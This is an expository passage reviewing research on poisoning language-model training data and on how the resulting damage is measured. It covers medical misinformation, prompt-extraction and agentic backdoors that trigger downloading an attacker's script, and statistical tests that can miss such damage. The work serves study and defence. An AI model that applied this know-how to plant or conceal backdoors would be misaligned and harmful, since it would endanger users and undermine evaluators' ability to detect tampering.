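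Alber and colleagues poisoned the training data with thousands of fake medical articles, written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, that contradicted accepted practice, for example by playing down a treatment's risks. The articles made many different claims, so the researchers could not use a list of true and false answers to test the models. Instead, they had the poisoned and clean models continue plain openings, such as the name of a drug or procedure followed by "risks" or "treatment". Clinicians who did not know which model had written the text judged whether it could harm a patient. None of the published prompts is designed to draw out harmful text, although a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, calls them adversarial.

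Human review suits this attack because reviewers can catch dangerous claims that nobody anticipated. According to TechSpot, reviewers also found that the poisoned models wrote more harmful text even about medical subjects that the attack had not targeted.

The most quoted result concerns vaccines. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers report that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. Only an increase of 4.8 percentage points is plausible, though the wording could also mean a relative increase of 4.8%. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* says that people reviewed hundreds of passages and that 0.001% was the smallest dose with a significant effect. With, say, 500 passages from each model and a harmful share of around 20%, the standard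 error of the difference between the models would be about 2.5 points. A rise of 4.8 points would be just large enough to detect, but a relative rise of 4.8% would be only one point, which is too small.

TechSpot reports instead that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this dose. Small models make many medical errors even without poisoning, so it is hard to tell how much the poison contributed without knowing the clean model's error rate.

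### Success in any of several attempts

An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high success rate. To measure their prompt extraction attack, Zhang and colleagues scored each of 10 replies by how much of the prompt it repeated, then took the highest score. They also tried a handwritten request for the prompt several times on clean models. The poisoned models still leaked more at every size above 1 billion parameters, so repeated tries alone don't explain the difference.

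In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, researchers mainly from Berkeley, Illinois and Anthropic trained models to act as agents that run commands on a user's computer. The poison taught the models to respond to a trigger with a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur in an ordinary request. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The paper measures success over 32 attempts.

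For the path trigger, the 4B model had a Pass@32 success rate of 92.7%, the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 outputs contained the command. 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, rightly warns that this rate is not the probability of success in a single run.

Suppose that every prompt is equally susceptible and that each output contains the command with probability $p$. The chance of at least one success in 32 independent outputs is

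$$\text{Pass@32} = 1 - (1-p)^{32}.$$

Setting this to 0.927 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.073^{1/32} \approx 0.079,$$

or about 8% per output. But the paper also reports the measured rate per output, which is 50.9%.

The difference arises because some prompts are far more susceptible than others. If five of ten prompts always produce the command and the other five never do, Pass@32 and the rate per output are both 50%. The formula would convert that Pass@32 into a rate of only 2.1%, because it assumes that all prompts are equally susceptible. Equal susceptibility gives the lowest average rate per output for a given Pass@32, so the 8% is a lower bound.

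The next table applies the formula to four of the paper's results after all training stages. Each measured figure is an average over three training runs.

| Model and trigger | Pass@32 | Rate per output if all prompts were equal | Measured rate per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, path | 92.7% | 7.9% | 50.9% |
| 1.7B, path | 51.9% | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| 0.6B, path | 13.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 4B, rare string | 10.5% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

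The choice of measure also affects the comparison between model sizes. From 1.7B to 4B, Pass@32 rises by a factor of 1.8, but the rate per output rises by a factor of 4.7. Pass@32 cannot exceed 100%, so it shows less of the difference as attacks get stronger.

Pass@32 makes sense for a command that needs to run only once on one of many machines. It is less suitable for a false fact, since a person usually reads only one answer to a question. A study should use the same measure for attack success and false alarms. The paper's summary compares Pass@32 attack rates with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.06% of outputs on prompts without the rare string. Under Pass@32, the false-alarm rate reaches 1.0%, compared with 10.5% when the trigger is present. The backdoor is still fairly specific to the trigger, but less so than the summary's comparison suggests.

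The prompts may also explain part of the gap between the two triggers. For the rare string, the researchers used routine tasks such as searching files, and rejected any request to download or install something because it might set off the behaviour by itself. The path prompts were setup requests, some of which asked for a remote script. Clean models never produced the attacker's command on these prompts, so the poison was certainly responsible, but the poisoned models could have been reacting partly to the type of request. Repeating the prompts with another company's name in the path would test near-trigger accuracy and separate the effect of the trigger from that of the request type.

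### Later training can hide or reveal the attack

People mostly use chatbots and agents that have had further training after pretraining, so a test done right after pretraining can overstate or understate the effect of poisoning on the models they use.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, fine-tuning on clean examples made the attack more visible. The 4B model's Pass@32 for the path trigger averaged 30.2% after pretraining, but individual runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%, so someone who tested only the lowest run might have concluded that the poison had failed. Pass@32 was 92.0% after the clean fine-tuning and barely changed during preference training and reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the increase to the pretrained model not having learned the format in which an agent receives requests.

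Zhang and colleagues put poisoned and clean models through the same fine-tuning and preference training. They call an attack persistent if it still has a measurable effect compared with the clean model, which is a lenient standard. Denial of service, prompt extraction and belief manipulation met it, but an attack meant to make the models comply with harmful requests did not. A safety classifier found no consistent increase in unsafe replies. The trigger still often made these models write incoherent text, a different kind of damage that the classifier could not detect because it only checked whether replies were unsafe.

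Souly and colleagues found that their language-switching backdoor was much less persistent. When they trained a poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, attack success fell almost to zero. With a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples were enough to weaken the backdoor substantially. However, these examples directly teach the model to answer in English, so they are a stronger remedy than general training that does not involve the planted behaviour.

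The medical study also tried several remedies, including fine-tuning on 16,407 medical questions and answers, and found no significant reduction in harmful text. This is weak evidence that the harm persists, at least for the two remedies (a cautionary instruction and the retrieval of medical abstracts) tested on the model with 0.001% poison. If the poison added only 4.8 points of harm, even a perfect remedy could remove only that much, and a review of a few hundred passages could easily miss the difference.

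Results can also vary a lot between training runs. For the 1.7B agent and the path trigger, final Pass@32 ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs with the same dose. Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 models, which matches seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three training stages with no repeat runs. Variation between runs probably doesn't explain their large effects, such as nearly constant gibberish, but it may explain smaller differences between their model sizes.

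### How far the 250-document result extends

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents can backdoor a model with 13 billion parameters, even though they made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. The attack worked about equally well on the smallest model, where the same number of documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens. This is good evidence that the poison's share of the training data can be a misleading measure of the dose, but it doesn't show that 250 documents are enough for other attacks.

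Models easily learn to produce gibberish, and nothing in ordinary text contradicts the link between a made-up trigger and random tokens. A false fact competes with every true statement of the same fact, and larger training sets contain more of those statements. The researchers also measured the gibberish attack before the models were trained as chatbots. When *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested 250 poisoned documents in five combinations of model size and trigger, the final agents never produced the attacker's command.

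With 2,500 documents, the 4B agent did produce it for 1.4% of prompts with the rare string (about 14 of 1,000), or in roughly 22 of 32,000 outputs. With 50,000 documents, the rate fell to 0.8%. The researchers attribute this reversal to chance, since each dose had only one training run. The results support the claim that the attack can survive at a very low dose, but they are not enough to estimate how its success changes with the dose.

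Zhang and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate only for the denial-of-service attack, which clearly persisted at 0.001% but not at lower rates. They tested the false-belief attack only at 0.1%, a hundred times that rate.

Even for one behaviour, the number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the training settings. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages and held other settings fixed, attack success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples in total. But with 1,000 examples, changing the learning rate moved the number needed from 20 to 90.

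### Whether the models had enough ability to lose

All four studies conclude that poisoning leaves general ability largely intact. The tests can support this only if the models could do them without poisoning, and small models trained from scratch often can't. The scores below are for two clean 7B models. Zhang and colleagues trained one on about 5% of the usual text, and the other is the original, fully trained version.

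| Benchmark | Expected from guessing | 7B, about 5% of the text | 7B, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 25% | 21% | 29% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 25% | 37% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 50% | 53% | 73% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 50% | 55% | 67% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 43% | 56% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 50% | 73% | 79% |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 59% | 73% |
| SciQ (science) | 25% | 81% | 93% |

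On the first four tests, the model trained on less text scored at most five points above chance, so only the other four could have shown a serious loss. Zhang and colleagues report no significant differences for poisoned models, but they don't publish those models' scores, so readers can't check for a small decline on the other four tests. They also consider their models reasonable approximations of fully trained ones, which seems too generous for measuring lost ability when the ARC-Challenge score has fallen from 37% to chance.

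*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* has stronger evidence. Its 12 poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for its single clean 4B model. Guessing would give about 35%, so scores had plenty of room to fall. WinoGrande was again near chance and contributed little. Averaging over 12 models could hide damage to one of them, and a single clean model doesn't show how much clean runs differ.

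The paper's test of command-line skill is less sensitive. Poisoned 4B models wrote exactly the right command for 11.5% of 300 requests, compared with 11.9% for the clean model, a difference of about one request. The poisoned models chose the right first word, usually the name of the program, for 67.2% of requests, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. The clean model's higher score on this second measure leaves more room to detect a decline, but a command with the right first word can still do the wrong thing.

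Souly and colleagues report no benchmark scores for the 72 models they trained from scratch. They instead tested the effect of poisoned pretraining data on an existing Pythia model that had already completed most of its training. They replaced 5 of its last 1,000 batches with poison and compared the result with the original. Scores on eight benchmarks changed by between −1.0 and +0.6 percentage points. Rerunning the original model on LogiQA, a logic test, gave a score 1.5 points higher than the published one, so changes this small mean little. The model also scored below the 25% expected from guessing on LogiQA, but it scored about 69% on ARC-Easy and 76% on PIQA, where a real loss could have shown.

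The timing of this check weakens it somewhat, because the model had trained on 995 clean batches after the poison, and attack success declines during such training. A benchmark score from this point doesn't show that the model was undamaged when the backdoor was strongest.

Their fine-tuned Llama avoids that problem because they measured both things on the same model. It complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. It scored 54% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 84% for the original and 41% for a version fine-tuned without poison. As on ARC-Easy, fine-tuning itself caused much of the drop. The poisoned model also refused 39% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, a loss of usefulness that a benchmark counting only correct answers would miss. The original refused 6% and the version fine-tuned without poison refused 29%. With 100 questions per test, the difference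 between 29% and 39% could be chance, but the increase from 6% to 39% could not.

The result for the medical models is the most doubtful. Alber and colleagues report that poisoned and clean models performed equally well on the usual medical benchmarks, which include questions from licensing and entrance exams. Their models had at most 4 billion parameters and were trained on about 105 billion tokens. Zhang's larger models, trained on a similar amount of text, did no better than guessing on the harder grade-school science questions, so it would be surprising if Alber's smaller models could pass a medical exam. If the poisoned and clean models were both guessing, their equal scores don't show how the poison affected their medical knowledge.

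The same tests give different results for a more capable model. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on either clean or poisoned examples about vaccines.

| Benchmark | Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 81.93% | 78.87% | −3.06 |
| MedMCQA | 73.58% | 69.88% | −3.70 |
| PubMedQA | 64.30% | 62.30% | −2.00 |

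The MedMCQA difference between the two versions is nearly four times what sampling of questions would typically produce, based on the paper's published standard errors, though the paper describes the versions as similar. A version poisoned with false advice about drugs also lost 6.5 points on PubMedQA, while one poisoned with bad advice about medical tests scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart on MedQA. These benchmarks can therefore detect a loss of medical knowledge in a model that starts with enough of it. But the poisoned GPT-4o versions were trained only on poisoned examples, a far heavier dose than 0.001% of a pretraining set, so their losses don't imply that the smaller medical models lost knowledge too.

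## Comparing benchmark scores before and after training

Even when a model scores high enough before training for a drop to be measurable, a before-and-after comparison such as PoisonForge's can't separate the effect of the false content from the effect of further training. Adding a control model trained on clean data makes this possible.

### Separating the poison from the training

Let $A_0$ be the accuracy of the base model, $A_C$ that of the clean-trained control and $A_P$ that of the poisoned model. Adding and subtracting $A_C$ gives

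$$A_P - A_0 = (A_C - A_0) + (A_P - A_C).$$

The left side is the change in score from before to after training. The first bracket is the change that occurs even when the training data are truthful. The second is the matched difference, the only part of the change that the false content could explain. The equation holds for any three numbers, but the second bracket isolates the effect of the poison only if the control is closely matched.

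Tian and Rizoiu worked this out for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model with 9 billion parameters. In one pair of models, they trained one on documents that named Madrid as the capital of Spain and the other on documents that named Beijing. In another pair, one model's documents correctly placed the spleen on the left of the body, and the other's placed it on the right. The two sets of spleen documents had the same number of tokens and used the words "left" and "right" equally often. Every model then answered the same 14,042 MMLU questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent and differences in percentage points.

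| Training and prompt | Base | Control | Poisoned | Poisoned − base | Control − base | Poisoned − control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, no examples | 77.35 | 73.28 | 72.97 | −4.39 | −4.07 | −0.31 |
| Spleen, no examples | 77.35 | 69.56 | 69.35 | −8.00 | −7.79 | −0.21 |
| Capital, five examples | 72.07 | 73.24 | 72.08 | +0.01 | +1.17 | −1.16 |

The model trained on the false capital scored 4.39 points below the base model, and the model trained on the false spleen position scored 8 points below it. The controls, which were trained on true statements, lost nearly as much, so truthful training accounts for 93% of the first decline and 97% of the second. For the capital pair, the 95% interval for the difference between the falsely trained model and its matched control runs from −0.855 to +0.235 points, which includes zero.

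Training on the false spleen documents made the model prefer the wrong answer on all 12 direct probes about the organ's position. But only six MMLU questions mention the spleen. Two of them are about its position, and the poisoned model answered both correctly.

The last row of the table, where the prompt included five solved example questions, shows the opposite error. Truthful training raised the score by 1.17 points, but the poisoned model scored 1.16 points below its control, so a before-and-after comparison would have shown almost no change. The interval for that matched difference, −1.65 to −0.66, excludes zero. Tian and Rizoiu ran this test after seeing the results without examples, so it needs confirmation, but it is a good reason not to treat an unchanged score as proof that a model is undamaged.

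A control model whose training differs in other ways can't isolate the effect of the falsehoods. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu mixed poisoned documents with ordinary instruction training, and the resulting models scored 2.04 and 1.57 points below models trained on instructions alone. The instruction-only models had received twice as much instruction training, and no model received true documents plus instructions. The gap could therefore come from the falsehoods, from training on documents of any kind, or from the smaller amount of instruction training.

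### Forgetting

The drop in scores that the controls share with the poisoned models is probably due to forgetting. A model uses the same weights for many skills, so when training adjusts them to fit new text, older skills can get worse. This can happen whether the new text is true or false, and narrow, repetitive text is especially likely to cause it.

The pattern of errors fits this explanation. Both capital models missed the same 750 questions that the base model had answered correctly, and both spleen models missed the same 1,423. If these losses were unrelated, the two sets would share about 98 questions, but they share 440. This suggests that some of the base model's correct answers were fragile enough to be lost in almost any training of this kind. Tian and Rizoiu call the shared losses consistent with forgetting but do not claim to have identified the mechanism.

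The clean-trained capital model scored 73.24% with five examples and 73.28% without. The base model's score fell by more than 5 points when it was given examples, which is unusual. So whether the clean-trained model appears to have forgotten anything depends on which of the base model's two scores we compare it with.

### Losses in single subjects

An average over MMLU's 57 subjects can hide large losses in a few of them. Compared with the base model, the poisoned capital model lost points in 49 subjects and the poisoned spleen model in 56. Scores on Global Facts fell by 12.0 points after the capital training and 2.0 after the spleen training, while scores on College Medicine fell by 0.6 points after the capital training and 9.2 after the spleen training.

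The false claim about the spleen does not seem to explain the medical losses. In Anatomy, the base model answered 106 of 135 questions correctly, the poisoned spleen model answered 85, and the control, which was trained on documents that correctly place the spleen on the left, answered 84. The poisoned model scored one question higher than its matched control.

Some subjects have only 100 questions, so their scores can also differ widely by chance, and the worst of 57 results will tend to be an unlucky one. Scores in four subjects (Abstract Algebra, Anatomy, Elementary Mathematics and College Mathematics) fell by at least 10 points after both kinds of poisoned training, which makes chance a less likely explanation. It is still possible, because both comparisons use the same base model. A lucky base score in Abstract Algebra, for example, would exaggerate both losses in that subject.

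*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for this situation. The test takes the largest drop on any benchmark, adjusted for the number of questions, and compares it with simulations of the largest drop that would occur if no benchmark had really declined. The paper also describes a pooled test that treats all the questions as one benchmark. The pooled test is better at finding a small loss spread over many tasks, while the first test is better at finding a loss in a single task.

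Researchers can use a first experiment to find where a change is concentrated and a second to confirm it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this with models fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice. In a preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change, although some kinds had clearly shifted. Kaplan then wrote new questions for the two with the clearest shifts and reported only the results from the new questions.

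### Counting the questions that changed

Two models that answer the same questions can be compared one question at a time. This table uses the capital pair's totals from prompts without examples.

| | Poisoned model right | Poisoned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Control right | 9,522 | 768 |
| Control wrong | 724 | 3,028 |

The 9,522 questions that both models got right and the 3,028 that both got wrong contribute nothing to the difference in score. If the false content had no overall effect, each of the remaining 1,492 questions would be equally likely to favour either model. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from even. With $b = 768$ and $c = 724$, its statistic is

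$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{44^2}{1492} \approx 1.30.$$

A value above 3.84 would be significant at the usual 5% level. The exact version of the test gives a p-value of 0.266, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 27% of the time. For the spleen pair, the counts are 232 and 202, and the p-value is 0.164.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from having tested on one set of questions instead of another. For a small difference between paired scores, it is approximately

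$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of questions. This gives 0.28 points for the capital pair and 0.15 for the spleen pair. A researcher who treated the scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would get about 0.53 and 0.55.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this gain in precision "free" because it requires no further testing, only the results for each question. Kübler and colleagues estimate that for typical compressed models, the unpaired method overstates the error by a factor of about 2.2. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems. Two models would need to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant and by about 8 for a paired one. If researchers also averaged many answers to each problem, 2 to 4 points would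 be enough.

The two models in the capital pair disagreed on 10.6% of the questions, although their scores were only 0.31 points apart. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) found the same pattern in 1,707 comparisons between original models and versions compressed to save memory. The median share of questions on which the two models differed was about five times the median change in accuracy. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

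Changed answers alone are therefore not a sign of tampering. When Kübler and colleagues reran the same 8-billion-parameter Llama, 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. With different hardware or software settings, 2.4% to 2.8% switched, with no significant loss of accuracy. Kaplan recommends that every evaluation include such a comparison of a model with itself, to check that the measured difference is close to zero when nothing has changed.

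### What the error bars leave out

The interval from −0.855 to +0.235 accounts for variation in the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs. When Tian and Rizoiu trained two more capital pairs on the same documents with new random seeds, the matched differences were −0.349 and +10.447 points.

The last poisoned model outscored its control by about 10 points because the control's score collapsed to 61.07%. The poisoned model scored about 71.5%, close to the other poisoned models. The mean of the three differences is +3.3 points with a standard error of 3.6, so three runs are too few to estimate the average effect well. The differences for the spleen pairs varied much less, from −0.214 to −0.043. All the runs for each topic used the same documents, so the spread within each topic doesn't include variation from other falsehoods or wordings.

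Singh found a similar problem with compression methods that use a random sample of text to decide how to simplify a model's weights. On MMLU, scores varied between samples by 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from the questions. In five of eight comparisons, changing only the sample could reverse which of two methods scored higher.

Related questions can also make error bars too narrow. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error was three times as large. The same problem arises when a poisoning study asks about one targeted fact in ten ways, because the ten answers are not independent.

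When a model judges the answers, the choice of judge and instructions is another source of error in the scores. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that included this variation.

### Testing a claim of "similar performance"

These methods can test the claim in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* that its clean and poisoned GPT-4o models performed similarly on medical benchmarks. One of the paper's headings makes the stronger claim that the attacks "do not degrade model capabilities". The vaccine models were one of three pairs, and the other two concerned prescribing drugs and ordering diagnostic tests.

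The paper gives a standard error for each score. Without the results for individual questions, we have to treat the scores as unpaired, so the standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. For the vaccine models on MedMCQA, this is

$$\sqrt{0.68^2 + 0.72^2} \approx 0.99,$$

so the gap of 3.70 points is about 3.7 standard errors. The next table does the same for all nine comparisons. The last column gives the range of differences compatible with the scores at 90% confidence.

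| Task | Benchmark | Clean | Poisoned | Difference | Standard errors from zero | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | MedQA | 81.93 | 78.87 | −3.06 | 1.9 | −5.7 to −0.5 |
| Vaccine | MedMCQA | 73.58 | 69.88 | −3.70 | 3.7 | −5.3 to −2.1 |
| Vaccine | PubMedQA | 64.30 | 62.30 | −2.00 | 0.9 | −5.5 to +1.5 |
| Drug | MedQA | 80.83 | 80.20 | −0.63 | 0.4 | −3.2 to +2.0 |
| Drug | MedMCQA | 73.06 | 71.72 | −1.34 | 1.4 | −3.0 to +0.3 |
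| Drug | PubMedQA | 67.70 | 61.20 | −6.50 | 3.1 | −10.0 to −3.0 |
| Tests | MedQA | 80.20 | 81.46 | +1.26 | 0.8 | −1.3 to +3.8 |
| Tests | MedMCQA | 72.36 | 72.70 | +0.34 | 0.4 | −1.3 to +1.9 |
| Tests | PubMedQA | 61.60 | 64.30 | +2.70 | 1.3 | −0.8 to +6.2 |

If the poison had no effect and the nine comparisons were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. Holm's correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight and so on. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, can apply it to every comparison a researcher makes, including those that would otherwise go unreported. After correction, the two smallest p-values rise from about 0.0002 and 0.002 to about 0.002 and 0.016. These two results are still significant, but the other seven are not. Because the models answered the same benchmarks,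 a paired analysis would probably give smaller standard errors and might make the vaccine result on MedQA significant too.

Of the two significant results, the vaccine model's on MedMCQA is more convincing than the drug model's on PubMedQA. On PubMedQA, the three clean models scored 61.60%, 64.30% and 67.70%, a spread almost as large as the 6.5-point gap for the drug task. The drug task's control has the highest of these scores, and the poisoned drug model is only 0.4 points below the lowest, so much of the gap may come from an unusually good control. On MedMCQA, the clean models are within 1.3 points of one another, and the poisoned vaccine model is about 2.5 points below the lowest. The three controls had different training data, so they are only a rough guide to how much repeated runs would vary, but the paper mentions no repeated runs.

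The vaccine model therefore probably lost a little medical knowledge, though with one run per condition we can't be sure that the poison caused it. "Similar" is fair if a loss of three or four points counts as minor, but the heading overstates the result. An earlier version, *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4 and reported that skills outside the attack appeared "unaffected". The journal version added "or minimally affected", which is closer to its results.

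The published table has no row for the original GPT-4o, although its caption mentions one, so readers can calculate the matched difference but not how much the models lost through fine-tuning itself.

### Showing that two models are equivalent

The seven other comparisons do not rule out damage. The vaccine difference on PubMedQA is not significant, but its interval includes a loss of more than 5 points. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that a non-significant result can mean either that the models are equivalent or that the test was too small to find the difference. On a benchmark with ten questions, almost every pair of models would be "not significantly different".

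To show equivalence, researchers have to choose a margin, $m$, before the test, below which a difference is too small to matter. They use two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss of $m$ or more and the other a gain of $m$ or more. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-m$ and $+m$. If only a loss would matter, as in most checks for damage, the lower end of the interval only needs to be above $-m$. Statisticians call this weaker result non-inferiority.

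If the medical study had used a margin of 2 points, only one of the nine comparisons, the test-ordering models on MedMCQA, would have shown equivalence. The two significant results would have shown a loss greater than the margin, and the other six would have been inconclusive. All three test-ordering comparisons would have passed the weaker check for a loss.

The number of questions needed depends on the margin and on $p_d$, the share of questions on which one model is right and the other wrong. For an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the models really are equally accurate, Singh uses the standard formula, which comes to

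$$n \approx \frac{6.18\,p_d}{m^2}.$$

For compressed models on MMLU, the typical $p_d$ is 0.14, so a 2-point margin requires 2,164 questions and a 1-point margin requires 8,656. The capital pair disagreed on 10.6% of questions and would need about 6,600 for a 1-point margin, which is less than half of MMLU. Its 90% interval, roughly −0.77 to +0.14 points, lies within that margin. However, Tian and Rizoiu do not report choosing a margin in advance. The pair with the collapsed control would have fallen far outside the 1-point margin.

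An equivalence margin chosen after seeing the results supports a weaker claim than one chosen beforehand. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) suggests describing it as an exclusion bound instead. For the capital pair, we could say that the data rule out a loss of more than about 0.8 points in that training run, without claiming that the models are equivalent.

The size of the margin also needs a justification, because a wide margin makes almost any two models equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points to match the tolerance in its difficulty levels. Four models' scores differed significantly between the languages, by up to 4.8 points, but all the differences were well within the margin. A 10-point margin is reasonable for deciding whether two sets of puzzles are about equally hard, but for a poisoned medical model it would allow a serious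 loss of knowledge to pass.

Researchers rarely set a margin, at least in work on compression. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with a margin stated in advance, and none came with results for individual questions on the tasks it covered, so nobody else could run a paired test. Singh doesn't say that any of the claims is false, and most of the evaluations that could be assessed appear to have had enough questions to test a 2-point margin.

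### Scores near the floor or the ceiling

On a multiple-choice test, guessing sets a floor and also hides part of any loss above it. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses evenly among four options for the rest, its expected score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.25 + 0.75k.$$

If a model guesses evenly among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, forgetting the answers to 4% of the questions lowers its score by only 3 points. Real models don't guess evenly, so correcting scores for guessing this way is only approximate.

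Software problems can also cause a floor effect. In tests by Kübler and colleagues, a large Llama model scored close to zero on a set of hard maths problems because of a mismatch in how the software read its answers, so they left the test out for that model.

A model may still answer easy questions correctly after moderate damage. The same researchers ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers. On 5,604 questions, it was either right every time or wrong every time. They suggest removing such questions when testing compressed models. This nearly halves the number of questions, and in their two examples it kept 86% and 89% of those on which the models differed.

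Removing questions that the model always gets right is a risky shortcut when testing for poison, because an attacker may well target a fact that one of those questions covers, such as the capital of France.

### Prompts, chat templates and answer extraction

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice test can change which model looks better. For the original capital pair, Tian and Rizoiu tried four orders on Moral Scenarios, one of MMLU's subjects. Depending on the order, the poisoned model scored anywhere from 13.3 points below its control to 8.4 points above it. The models' preferences for particular letters explain part of this variation. The control chose option D 40.6% of the time, compared with 28.8% for the poisoned model and 24.2% for the base model. Correcting for letter preference shrank the poisoned model's deficit in the standard order to 0.9 points.

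Using several option orders helps, but researchers still have to choose how to combine the results. When Tian and Rizoiu averaged the accuracy from each order, the poisoned model was 0.48 points ahead across MMLU. When they instead averaged each option's log-probability over the orders and then picked an answer, it was 2.45 points behind.

Chat templates cause a different kind of failure. Chat models take input with certain markers around each message, which the plain documents used in continued pretraining lack. After Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B had undergone such training, Tian and Rizoiu used the models' chat templates to ask them to reply with only the letter A or B.

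| Invalid replies out of 768 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on true statements | 768 | 271 |
| Trained on false statements | 648 | 0 |

Most of the invalid replies repeated passages from the background text used in training. If we counted them as wrong answers, the poisoned models would seem to have kept more of their ability than the controls. A study should therefore report invalid replies separately. Valid replies can also be uninformative, as with the poisoned Llama, whose 120 valid replies were all "B".

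The program that extracts the answer from a reply can affect a benchmark score more than any change to the model. On GSM8K, a test of school maths, Singh raised one model's score from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only this program and scoring the same replies. Bugs in the software that runs the model can be just as misleading. Kübler and colleagues saw the score of a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama fall from 57.2% to 17.7%, but the drop was much smaller when they checked it with different software. All the models in a comparison need the same software and prompts, and a sudden large drop is a reason to read some of the replies before blaming the training.

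Reasoning settings belong on this list too. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on different mixtures of sound and harmful medical advice. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour showed no detectable change until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same models' behaviour changed steadily as the harmful share rose. Kaplan measured behaviour such as compliance with harmful requests, not accuracy. A poisoned model's factual answers could depend on the setting in a similar way, so it makes sense to test with reasoning both on and off.

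### Benchmark questions in the training data

A benchmark is contaminated if the model has already seen its questions or answers in training. MMLU has been public since 2020, so a model trained on web text may have memorised some of its answers. Further training can disrupt this memorisation, and the resulting drop in score would look like a loss of ability in a before-and-after comparison. A control model trained on clean data largely solves this problem, because it starts with the same memorised answers as the poisoned model and is likely to lose a similar number of them.

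Comparing the poisoned model with a control trained on truthful documents doesn't isolate changes in unrelated abilities if the added documents overlap with the benchmark. For example, if the benchmark includes a question about the capital of Spain, the control learns the right answer from the truthful documents, while the poisoned model learns the wrong one from the false documents. The resulting difference in scores is a real effect of the attack, but it doesn't measure unrelated abilities. Researchers can avoid this by removing questions about the targeted fact from the benchmark and reporting the results on them separately. A search for shared words will find most of these questions, but it will miss one like "In which city does the Spanish parliament sit?"

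## Whether a false fact changes decisions, reasoning and free text

Much of what people ask a chatbot for, such as a travel plan, a briefing or a piece of code, depends on facts they don't ask for directly. Similarly, the answer to which city the Spanish parliament sits in depends on the capital of Spain. A direct probe, which asks only for the fact itself, doesn't test whether a planted falsehood affects the results that depend on it.

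The probe can overstate or understate how much a false fact affects other tasks. A model trained on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin" has seen almost exactly the completion that the probe tests, so a false answer there may not carry over to other tasks. A model that narrowly prefers the true answer on the probe can still give the false one elsewhere.

Multi-step tests of edited facts, such as MQuAKE, address part of this problem, but a model can fail them because it reasons badly. Tian and Rizoiu designed a test in which the model only answers yes-or-no questions and a fixed program makes the decision.

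### A guessing game with a fixed rule

In "Guess the Capital", the program has to find a country's capital on a board of eight cards: the true capital, the false one from the training data and six other capitals. Its only clues are the model's answers to seven questions. The model is never shown the board, and its training data contain nothing about the game.

Each question names four of the eight cities and asks whether the capital is one of them. The groups follow a code that gives every card its own pattern of seven correct answers, and any two patterns differ in exactly four places. Here are three of the eight patterns on an invented board for France.

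| Card | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
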